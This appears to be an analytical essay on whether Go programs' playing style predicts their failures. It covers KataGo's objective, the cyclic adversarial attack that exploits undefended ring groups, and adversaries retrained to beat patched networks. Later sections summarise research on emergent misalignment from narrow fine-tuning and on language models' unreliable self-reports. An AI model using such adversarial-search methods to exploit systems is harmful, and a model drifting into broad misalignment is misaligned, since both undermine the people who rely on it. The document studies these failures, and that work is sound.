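The programs' objectives explain some of these traits. AlphaGo maximized its estimated chance of winning regardless of the margin, so it would give up points to raise that chance even slightly. Such moves look slack or timid to people, who mostly try to gain territory. In its second game against Fan, AlphaGo could have captured some white stones in a corner but chose another move, which may have been the safer way to win.

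KataGo also cares about the score. Wu wanted it to be useful for analysing human games and for playing with handicaps, where a program that sees only wins and losses has little reason to prefer one move over another once the result looks certain. In his 2019 training run, the search rated a final margin of x points as

sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second term rewards a better score, where x₀ is the margin the network predicts at the start of the search, b is the width of the board, and c sets how much the score matters. Wu first set c to 0.5 and later to 0.4.

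Suppose KataGo's predicted result is a 10-point win. A safe move has a 99 percent chance of winning by 5 points, and an ambitious one has a 97 percent chance of winning by 15. If either fails, KataGo loses by 5. AlphaGo's objective favours the safe move. With c at 0.4, KataGo's formula gives the safe move about 0.91 and the ambitious one about 1.00, so it would choose the ambitious move.

The formula also affects how KataGo plays when it is behind. Suppose its predicted result is a loss by 18 points, roughly the size of Shin's head start. A steady move would reduce the loss to 14 points, while a gamble would either win by 22 or lose by 28. If the steady move is sure to lose, a program that counts only wins should take the gamble however small its chance of success. By KataGo's formula, the gamble is better only if it works more than about 7 percent of the time. Wu chose a curve that flattens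 at both ends so that the program would not play for large but unlikely gains. This fits Shin's remark about desperate risks well, if the program he played used a similar formula.

KataGo's search probably discourages gambling too. A person who is losing can set a trap and hope the opponent misses the answer. KataGo's search predicts the opponent's replies with its own network, so if the network finds the right reply, the search rates the trap as worthless. Wu notes that in many strategy games strong players choose simple moves when they are winning and look for complications when they are losing. KataGo's network can learn to do this, because global pooling lets its choice of local moves depend on the state of the whole board. But a complication that would confuse a tired human may not work against the copy of KataGo that the search uses as an opponent.

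### What the descriptions got right

Knowing these traits helps predict ordinary games. A player facing AlphaGo could expect it to let its lead shrink but not disappear. Shin could expect KataGo to reduce his lead gradually rather than bet everything on one fight. Korea JoongAng Daily compared their second game to a horror film, with KataGo pursuing Shin for nearly five hours. KataGo narrowed the gap but never took the lead. Shin had studied KataGo for months before the match, according to The Korea Times, and his territorial approach makes sense against an opponent that rarely gambles.

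Shin gave his description after the match, so the match is not an independent test of it. His account of his own style, given beforehand, was incomplete. He had said he would avoid fighting as much as possible, yet he started the decisive fight of the second game at move 102. He told reporters that he made the cut only because he had checked the clock and seen that he had time to spare, a condition nobody could have learned from his moves alone.

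### AlphaGo's fourth game with Lee Sedol

Lee had already lost the match when he won the fourth game on 13 March 2016. AlphaGo, playing Black, was ahead until Lee's move 78, which many professionals later called the "divine move". AlphaGo responded incorrectly, its position deteriorated, and it resigned after move 180. Its developers had set it to resign when its estimated chance of winning dropped below 20 percent.

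Aja Huang, a member of the AlphaGo team, explained the loss in a talk that June. AlphaGo's networks had not rated move 78 as a likely play for White, so they guided the search poorly once Lee played it. By then the team had corrected the fault, and Huang said the new version would keep Black's advantage in the same position. If so, AlphaGo lost because it answered badly, and Lee's move did not win by force.

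This resembles KataGo's mistakes in ring positions, where the policy head gives important moves very low probabilities and the search reaches them late or not at all. But Lee's move was hard to find, and Lee, one of the best players in the world, reached the position by playing good Go. He did not win again in the match. The cyclic attack takes far less skill, and a beginner could often find the move that would defeat it.

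After AlphaGo's first three games, Ke Jie thought he would probably lose to it, but its mistakes in the fourth restored some of his confidence. In May 2017 he played AlphaGo Master and lost all three games. The fourth game had revealed a real fault in AlphaGo's steady play, but not the extent of that fault. It was also a poor guide to how AlphaGo would do against Ke, partly because the program had improved again.

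### The same impressions in ring positions

The descriptions fit poorly with how KataGo played against the cyclic attack. A cautious player who is far ahead will normally spend a move on a large group that might be in danger. In the game Pelrine analysed, KataGo neglected its ring-shaped group for more than a hundred moves. Wang and colleagues write that a human would easily see and avoid such a trap.

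KataGo was still cautious when it neglected the ring. Its caution depends on its network's estimates, and the objective that makes it look sensible in ordinary games also leads it to leave a ring undefended when the network rates the ring as safe. Observers had seen how KataGo handles dangers that its network detects, and could easily assume that the network detected all the obvious ones.

Wang and colleagues report that every loss by the patched victims came from a capture that the victim had misjudged, and never simply from playing too timidly. Pelrine looked for timid losses in his sample of games from the adversary's training. Someone who took the word "conservative" at face value might also have mistaken the weakness, expecting such a program to lose by giving up too much territory.

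People who judge by style can even misjudge which of two networks is more vulnerable to the adversary. An early KataGo network made needless defensive moves that sometimes saved it from the adversary, yet it looked weaker than its calmer successors and was weaker in ordinary games.

None of this is direct evidence about AlphaGo. DeepMind never released it and retired it in 2017, so outsiders could not set up rings against it. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which follow the same methods, do misjudge rings. AlphaGo may well have had the same weakness, but that is a guess based on similar programs.

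### Playing like a program

Shin is nicknamed "Shin-telligence" because he plays so much like a program. Korea JoongAng Daily uses the nickname to explain how he followed more than 50 moves of a complicated corner sequence without a mistake. Yet he is very unlikely to be prone to the same blunders as KataGo, because if amateurs can see that a ring is in danger, the world's best player should see it too. This is an inference, since none of the match reports mentions anyone testing him on such a position, but it suggests that similar style does not mean similar understanding.

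Other professionals have come to play more like programs. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures one aspect of style, called strategic tension. It is high when many groups and disputed areas depend on one another, so that a single move can affect several of them.

To calculate the tension, the researchers have KataGo predict who will own each point. They then add a stone at a random empty point, see how the predictions change, and repeat this many times. If the predictions for two groups tend to change together, the researchers record a strong link between them, with more weight for groups that are close together or short of liberties. They link groups to disputed areas in a similar way. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which grows when many strong links connect the same parts of the board.

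In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension began to rise around 2008, when the first strong search-based programs appeared, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. It has since settled above its old level, close to that of Leela Zero. Tension is highest among novices and lower among stronger players, so greater skill alone would not explain the rise. Cerioli and colleagues therefore interpret tension as a measure of style rather than skill. When they also compared the distance between successive moves and the number of captured stones, professionals since 2016 were close to the programs.

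Accuracy did not converge in the same way. In balanced positions, human error rates rise steadily through the late middle game, while those of tournament programs seem to stay low. Professionals have learned to play complicated positions but still make more mistakes in them than the programs do. People, however, handle rings far better than the programs do.

The tension measure would probably miss a ring in danger because it relies on KataGo's predictions of ownership. If KataGo rates a doomed ring as almost certainly safe, adding a stone elsewhere will hardly change the prediction, and the position will look calm. Cerioli and colleagues checked the ownership predictions against Leela Zero's, but Leela Zero also misjudges rings. A KataGo network trained on ring positions might do better.

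### How many games would reveal the weakness?

Perhaps the observers had not watched enough games. Suppose large, unsettled rings occur in 0.1 percent of ordinary games, the upper end of Wu's estimate. The chance that 1,000 games contain none is then 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. A person would have to watch about 3,000 games to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

A ring reveals the weakness only if the opponent attacks it and the program fails to defend. If this happens with one ring in ten, the estimate rises from 3,000 games to 30,000, far more than the 74 official games AlphaGo played.

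A long run of games without a failure limits how common the failure is likely to be. If a program fails in a share p of games, the chance of seeing no failure in n games is (1 − p)^n. For 300 games, this chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent, so someone who has watched 300 games without a failure can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 percent. For AlphaGo Master's 60 online wins in a row, the same calculation puts its rate of losing below about 5 percent.

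These limits hold only for games of the same kind, and an opponent who looks for the failure plays a different kind. Suppose a program loses 90 percent of the games in which someone attacks a large ring. If such attacks happen in 0.1 percent of ordinary games, it loses fewer than one ordinary game in a thousand to them. With the same network and playing style, it loses nine games in ten to an opponent who attacks a ring every time.

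The cyclic adversary comes close to this extreme, since it seems to induce a ring or near-ring in almost every game, even when it loses. That makes rings about a thousand times as common as Wu's upper estimate for ordinary games. Watching more professional games or self-play would have made the estimate for ordinary games more precise, but wouldn't have revealed much about this opponent.

### How people generalize from what they see

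The players wrongly assumed that a program that handles hard fights must also handle easy ones. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measures how people make this kind of inference about language models. It studies the "human generalization function", the rule by which a person who has seen a model answer one question predicts how it will do on another.

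Researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them the model's answer to a different question and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections, covering subjects such as law, mathematics and logical puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change people's estimates for the other. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and gathered 18,972 responses in all.

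People's revisions were fairly predictable. BERT scored 0.81 at identifying which held-out pairs of questions would change people's estimates, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It predicted a change 46 percent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. In one example, a right answer to an easy question about colour hardly affected expectations for a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer lowered them.

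This seems to conflict with the finding that people judge competence mainly from good performances. One possible reason is that people already expect a machine to get easy questions right, so they learn something new only from its mistakes. Ke Jie's renewed confidence after AlphaGo's only loss to Lee fits this pattern, though one player's reaction is weak evidence.

Some of the inferences people made were badly wrong. Llama-2, a language model from Meta, correctly tracked one football player's position through a series of swaps within a team. People who saw this became more confident that it could solve a nearly identical puzzle, but it failed. In another case, it worked out an economic quantity correctly and then got a simple sum wrong. A person who could do the first task could almost certainly do the second. Observers of KataGo reasoned the same way, because a human who wins difficult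 capturing races can normally tell when a large group is about to die.

Vafa and colleagues also show how a better model can give worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But if its success with advanced calculus persuades people to use it for all their mathematics, it will make mistakes on basic calculus that the first model never gets the chance to make. In symbols, the result in use is

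Σ h(x) t(x)

where t(x) is 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it does not, and h(x) is the share of uses that involve x. A fixed test holds h constant, whereas in practice h depends on what people believe about the model. The sampling problem in Go has the same form, except that an adversary chooses positions where it expects the program to fail, while a trusting user chooses questions where they expect the model to succeed.

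The researchers then compared eight models with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would form about them. If users trusted a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. If mistakes were so serious that users needed to be 99 percent sure before trusting a model, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca came first with 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

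The first result is clearer than the second, which depends on a difference of 0.013 over 500 sampled pairs and on BERT's predictions of what people would believe. The models are several generations old, and participants saw only one answer before revising their estimates. Go professionals watched whole games in a field they know very well, which should make their judgments better. The study therefore can't show how far professionals overestimate a Go program, but it shows that people without such expertise generalize from one success to another in ways that often don't match how machines perform.

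### The case for relying on style

One could argue in defence of the players' judgment that a program's style is still a good guide in nearly every unusual position. Wu trained KataGo on many games that no two experts would play. One player received extra free moves in 5 percent of games, and another 5 percent branched off into odd openings. In 2.5 percent of positions, the program tried an alternative move, sometimes a completely random one. He included these games so that KataGo could cope with handicaps and analyse amateurs' mistakes, and years of use by players at every level suggest that it generally can.

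Strange play alone isn't enough to beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues tried several simple programs with fixed, unorthodox strategies, and none did well against KataGo with the passing patch. The cyclic adversary's odd opening moves only put it behind, and it took about a million training games to find a strategy that worked.

This argument is strong when a position is unusual by accident. An amateur who invents an odd opening will almost certainly lose to KataGo, as its reputation suggests, and a few random moves are very unlikely to produce a large ring with an enemy group inside and a complete wall outside. A position can also be dangerous without looking strange, as Lan and colleagues' altered positions showed. A player choosing an opponent or a tool for analysing games can reasonably rely on KataGo's style and record, but these are a much weaker guide once the opponent has studied KataGo's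 losses and is choosing positions based on them.

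## Does learning from people make an agent's manner a better guide?

Strong human players also judge ring-shaped groups well, because they all know the capture rule. KataGo learned without human games, so nothing in its training tied strong play to this skill. A program that learned by imitating people might pick up the link along with the moves, and observers could then infer more from its style.

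Style could become a better guide to what the program does in unusual positions that arise naturally, such as a ring that forms by accident. It could also better predict what the program does in positions that an opponent found by searching for its mistakes, but that is a much harder test, because the opponent can keep searching until the prediction fails.

### Networks that learned from strong players

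The closest thing to a test in Go involves ResTNet, the hybrid of convolutional and transformer layers that was less vulnerable to rings than an ordinary network. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained it and, for comparison, a purely convolutional network on the same million games by people ranked 7 to 9 dan on the server Tygem. Both networks had ten blocks of layers, three of which were transformer blocks in the hybrid. With five seconds per move, each network won slightly more than half of its games against four small, early KataGo networks.

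The researchers then took 24 published games in which the cyclic adversary had played KataGo. They first checked whether each network could predict who would own each point at the end. They also had the networks play the adversary 30 times from each of several openings that already contained a ring. To win, a network had to recognise the danger and find the moves that saved its stones.

| Test | Convolutional network | Hybrid network |
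|---|---|---|
| Win rate against early KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |
| Squared error on ownership in ring positions | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Share of games in which the cyclic attack succeeded | 70.44% | 23.91% |

The ownership errors are large. Predictions run from −1 for White to 1 for Black, so a fully confident mistake has a squared error of 4, and a network that predicted 0 for every point would have an error of 1. If the figures are averages per point, the convolutional network's error was much higher than 1, and the hybrid's was about 1. If every prediction had been fully confident, the convolutional network would have predicted the wrong owner for about 65 percent of the points and the hybrid for about 27 percent, close to the shares of games they lost.

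Players of 7 dan would save such rings almost every time, but the convolutional network trained on their games usually lost them. Imitating strong players was not enough to pass on their judgement of rings. The adversary had trained against KataGo and had never played either network, so nobody had searched for these networks' own mistakes. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that an imitator's style predicts what it does in unusual positions, even when no opponent has looked for its weaknesses.

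However, the experiment can't show whether human games helped a little, because Ju and colleagues did not train the same networks on self-play games. The convolutional network may also have failed partly because it was shallow. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page on the project's training site, warns that a six-block network has too few layers to take in the whole board and may be unusually weak when very large groups are in danger. The convolutional network's ten blocks are better than six but far fewer than the 40 in KataGo's 2022 network, though that network also misjudges rings.

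The hybrid learned from the same million games and did far better, so the design of the network made a large difference. Its advantage is less certain than it appears from the figures. Ju and colleagues' margin of error, about three percentage points, treats all 720 games as independent, although they came from only 24 openings. No one trained a new adversary against the hybrid either, and Tseng and colleagues' pure transformer did well against the original adversary only until the adversary trained against it.

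### What game records leave out

In *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu writes that large, unsettled rings are so rare in professional play that it is hard to find enough natural examples for training. At Wu's upper estimate of one game in a thousand, a million human games would include about 1,000 with such a ring. At the same rate, KataGo's own self-play would have produced about 57 times as many.

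The human examples should be better, though. Two copies of KataGo can misjudge a ring in the same way, while two strong human players will normally judge it correctly, so its owner defends it or the opponent captures it. But the game record will often contain only a quiet connecting move, played long before the danger became obvious. A network can learn to predict this move without learning why it was needed.

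The same two networks also had trouble with ladders, the long chases that people find fairly simple to read. Ju and colleagues collected 1,655,000 ladder positions from the Tygem games, more than one per game, which suggests that rarity is only part of the problem. They then froze each network and trained a small extra output to predict, from the network's internal activity, whether the fleeing stones would escape.

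On 166,500 test positions, this output was right 59 percent of the time with the convolutional network and 80 percent with the hybrid. Always giving the same answer would score about 50 percent, since half of the collected ladders succeed and half fail. The test is slightly harsh because it counts an uncertain answer as wrong, but the convolutional network had still learned surprisingly little about a tactic that its human teachers read easily.

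Human players work through a ladder in their heads before deciding whether to start it. If they see that it fails, they usually play something else, and the game record contains neither the ladder nor the reasoning that ruled it out. They also apply the capture rule to rings in their heads, so an imitator sees only the moves they chose afterwards.

### KataGo's human-imitation network

In July 2024 KataGo's developers released a network that predicts the moves of human players from 20 kyu to 9 dan, and of professionals in any year back to 1800. The user sets the rank or year, and the network adjusts its predictions. It has learned differences in style as well as strength. In the forum thread *KataGo v1.15.x*, the developer notes that the network's predictions for an early corner invasion change sharply between 2017 and 2018, when AlphaZero's methods were changing professional openings.

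KataGo's release notes, *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, compare the network's predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading". The network is therefore a good example of an agent that has learned a human manner of play without the reasoning behind it.

Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, measured how closely KataGo HumanSL imitates people. They used 1,000 games at each rank from the Fox server, most of them played before AlphaZero's openings became popular. With the network set to the players' rank, its highest-probability move matched the one played 40 percent of the time at 16 kyu and 56 percent at 9 dan. The network also tended to play farther from the opponent's last move than people do, perhaps because its input does not include the preceding positions.

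Its playing strength depended heavily on how the researchers used these predictions. They matched it against older programs of known strength, with 200 games at each setting:

| Rank setting | Opponent's approximate rank | Wins when playing the likeliest move | Wins when drawing moves at random from the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kyu | 8 kyu | 82.5% | 28% |
| 3 kyu | 3 kyu | 97.5% | 38.5% |
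| 2 dan | 2 dan | 96% | 24.5% |

Hsueh and Ikeda explain the first set of results as a kind of majority vote. Suppose six out of ten players would find a winning move and four would choose a losing one. A program that always plays the most likely move wins every time, although 40 percent of the people it imitates would lose. Drawing moves at random from the program's predictions brings back those players' mistakes. Because the predictions are imperfect, it also adds mistakes the players would not make, and in a long game one terrible move can be enough to lose.

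So a program can resemble 2-dan players move by move and still be much stronger or weaker than they are. Hsueh and Ikeda got win rates close to 50 percent with a compromise that favoured moves near the previous one, then raised each move's probability to a power slightly above 1, which makes likely moves even more likely.

Hsueh and Ikeda also found that mixing in predictions from KataGo's self-play network improved the accuracy of forecasts of professional moves, from 55.5 to 56.8 percent for games played in 2012 and from 56.6 to 58.6 percent for games from 2022. The self-play network's predictions must therefore contain information about professional play that the imitation network's predictions lack. They cite earlier work in which self-play networks did better in positions that require reading, while imitation networks came closer to human intuition. If the same is true here, imitation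 is weakest at the reading a person would do to save a ring.

### A test that would settle the question in Go

Neither KataGo's descriptions of the imitation network nor Hsueh and Ikeda's study includes a test on cyclic groups. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of human-trained and self-play networks on such positions either.

A fair comparison would start with two networks of the same design and size, one trained on human games and the other on self-play. Researchers would stop training when both had reached the same strength in ordinary games, then compare them in three ways:

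1. **Without search**, they would show both networks pairs of positions that differ only in whether a ring is closed. When opening the ring changes nothing important, a sound forecast should barely move.
2. **Against the existing adversary**, both networks would play from the same ring positions, with the same number of visits.
3. **Against new adversaries**, each network would face an opponent trained specifically to beat it, using the same amount of compute.

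If the human-trained network did better on the first two tests but not the third, imitation would make style a better guide in natural positions but not against an opponent that searches for mistakes. A third network, trained on human games without large rings, could show whether any improvement came from general human skill or just from the few rings in the records.

Running KataGo's imitation network on the forum's ring positions at several rank settings would be a much easier first step. It would have to run alone, because KataGo's ordinary network, which normally runs alongside it, would influence the evaluation. Older programs could provide further evidence. The developer writes in *KataGo v1.15.x* that Crazy Stone and Zen reached low to middle dan level without search by imitating human games, the usual method before AlphaZero.

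### What language models inherit from human text

Language models also learn by imitation, but the text they learn from includes definitions, arguments and descriptions of character as well as people's final choices. A model could therefore learn that certain kinds of conduct tend to go together in people, or learn a rule that it can apply to a new case. This makes it more likely than a Go network trained only on moves to show the same links between kinds of conduct that people do.

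Some evidence for such links comes from cases where training goes wrong. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a chat model on one narrow kind of bad conduct, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, could change its conduct broadly, an effect known as emergent misalignment. If the model's habits were independent of one another, its answers on unrelated subjects should have stayed the same.

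In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe emergent misalignment as broad but uneven, since a model's answers get worse on some questions more than on others. They varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task to see whether a model could learn it equally well without the wider damage. They found no strong example of this, which suggests that the narrow habit and the broader change are hard to separate, at least in that task.

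Fine-tuning changed the models' internal activations in similar ways for the training prompts and the unrelated evaluation prompts, with moderate to high overlap. The activations that the evaluation prompts produced before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. Research on persona features in 2025 and 2026 explores the related idea that a model internally represents a type of character, which training can strengthen or weaken. If one internal change affects many kinds of answers, a model's behavior in one area should reveal something about its behavior in another.

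This evidence gives limited support to the hope that manner is a useful guide in unusual but natural situations, since the evaluation questions weren't chosen by searching for each model's failures. The effect is uneven, so an observer can't tell from one bad answer where the others will be. The best clues came from internal activations, which an ordinary observer can't see. The experiments also track how bad conduct spreads after training, and they don't show that good conduct in familiar situations will extend equally far. They don't prove that the links came from human text either, because there was no comparable model that had learned without it.

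### Stated personality and observed conduct

Another way to learn about a model's character is to ask it. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compares language models' reports about their personality with their behavior and finds a dissociation between the two. It cites a paper by Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) whose title calls self-assessment tests "unreliable measures" of a model's personality.

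A model trained on many personality questionnaires can give consistent answers to one without behaving as those answers describe. People's self-descriptions can be wrong too, as Shin Jin-seo's was before his match with KataGo.

These findings weaken a model's descriptions of itself as evidence about its character more than they weaken other kinds of evidence. The players who called AlphaGo steady had watched its moves and had not asked it to describe itself. Even if a model's words match its actions poorly, its actions in one situation may still predict its actions in another. To test that, researchers would have to observe the same model in several kinds of situation, including rare ones, and check whether its rank among other models stayed roughly the same.

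### Robustness and model size

Language models become more capable as they grow, but it is less clear whether they also become harder to exploit. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), by Howe and colleagues, examines whether robustness consistently rises or falls with size. The earlier results it reviews are mixed. In image recognition, deeper and wider networks and more unlabelled training data have improved robustness, although work on scaling laws concluded that size alone would not solve the problem. For language models, some studies found improvements with size or with more computation when the model answers, while another found that scaling made some problems worse.

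Howe and colleagues point out that testing a few models with fixed amounts of compute can mislead, because attackers and defenders can both use more. In Go, for example, a KataGo network that never lost to the original cyclic adversary lost most of its games to a later adversary trained against that network.

This research concerns how agents behave in situations that an opponent has searched for, and learning from people has not reliably protected them there. Tseng and colleagues list language models alongside Go programs and image classifiers as systems that can fail badly on adversarial inputs. Language models have learned from far more human material than any Go network, so imitation alone evidently does not prevent such failures. It might still make them rarer or harder to find, but testing that would require a comparison with similar models that had learned in some other way.

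### Where the analogy with Go fails

Go has fixed rules that determine who loses. When KataGo loses a ring of stones it could have saved, everyone can agree that it made a mistake, and the adversary can learn from the result. With a language model, someone first has to decide what counts as acting out of character. An unexpected answer may be a sensible response to an unusual request, and two judges may score it differently.

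The failures can also differ in kind. When KataGo neglects a ring, its estimate of the position is wrong, but its objective stays the same. In emergent misalignment, training changes the kind of answer a model tends to give, which can happen without any factual mistake. The Go experiments are therefore a better analogy for hidden gaps in a model's skill than for changes in its character.

Tseng and colleagues give a further reason why robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than elsewhere. The game is adversarial by nature, so playing well normally does not fundamentally conflict with resisting attacks. If Go programs are still exploitable, it is reasonable to expect difficulty in more open settings. This argument applies to opponents that search for failures, and it is much weaker evidence of how often an ordinary user will run into a failure by accident.

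The Go adversaries also had the advantage of playing an opponent whose weights did not change. A company that runs a language model can monitor how people use it and retrain it when a problem is discovered. Retraining makes old exploits less reliable, but it can also make people's earlier impressions of the model out of date, since even narrow fine-tuning sometimes changes a model's behavior broadly. A model that people download and run themselves is more like KataGo, because its weights stay the same until someone replaces them.
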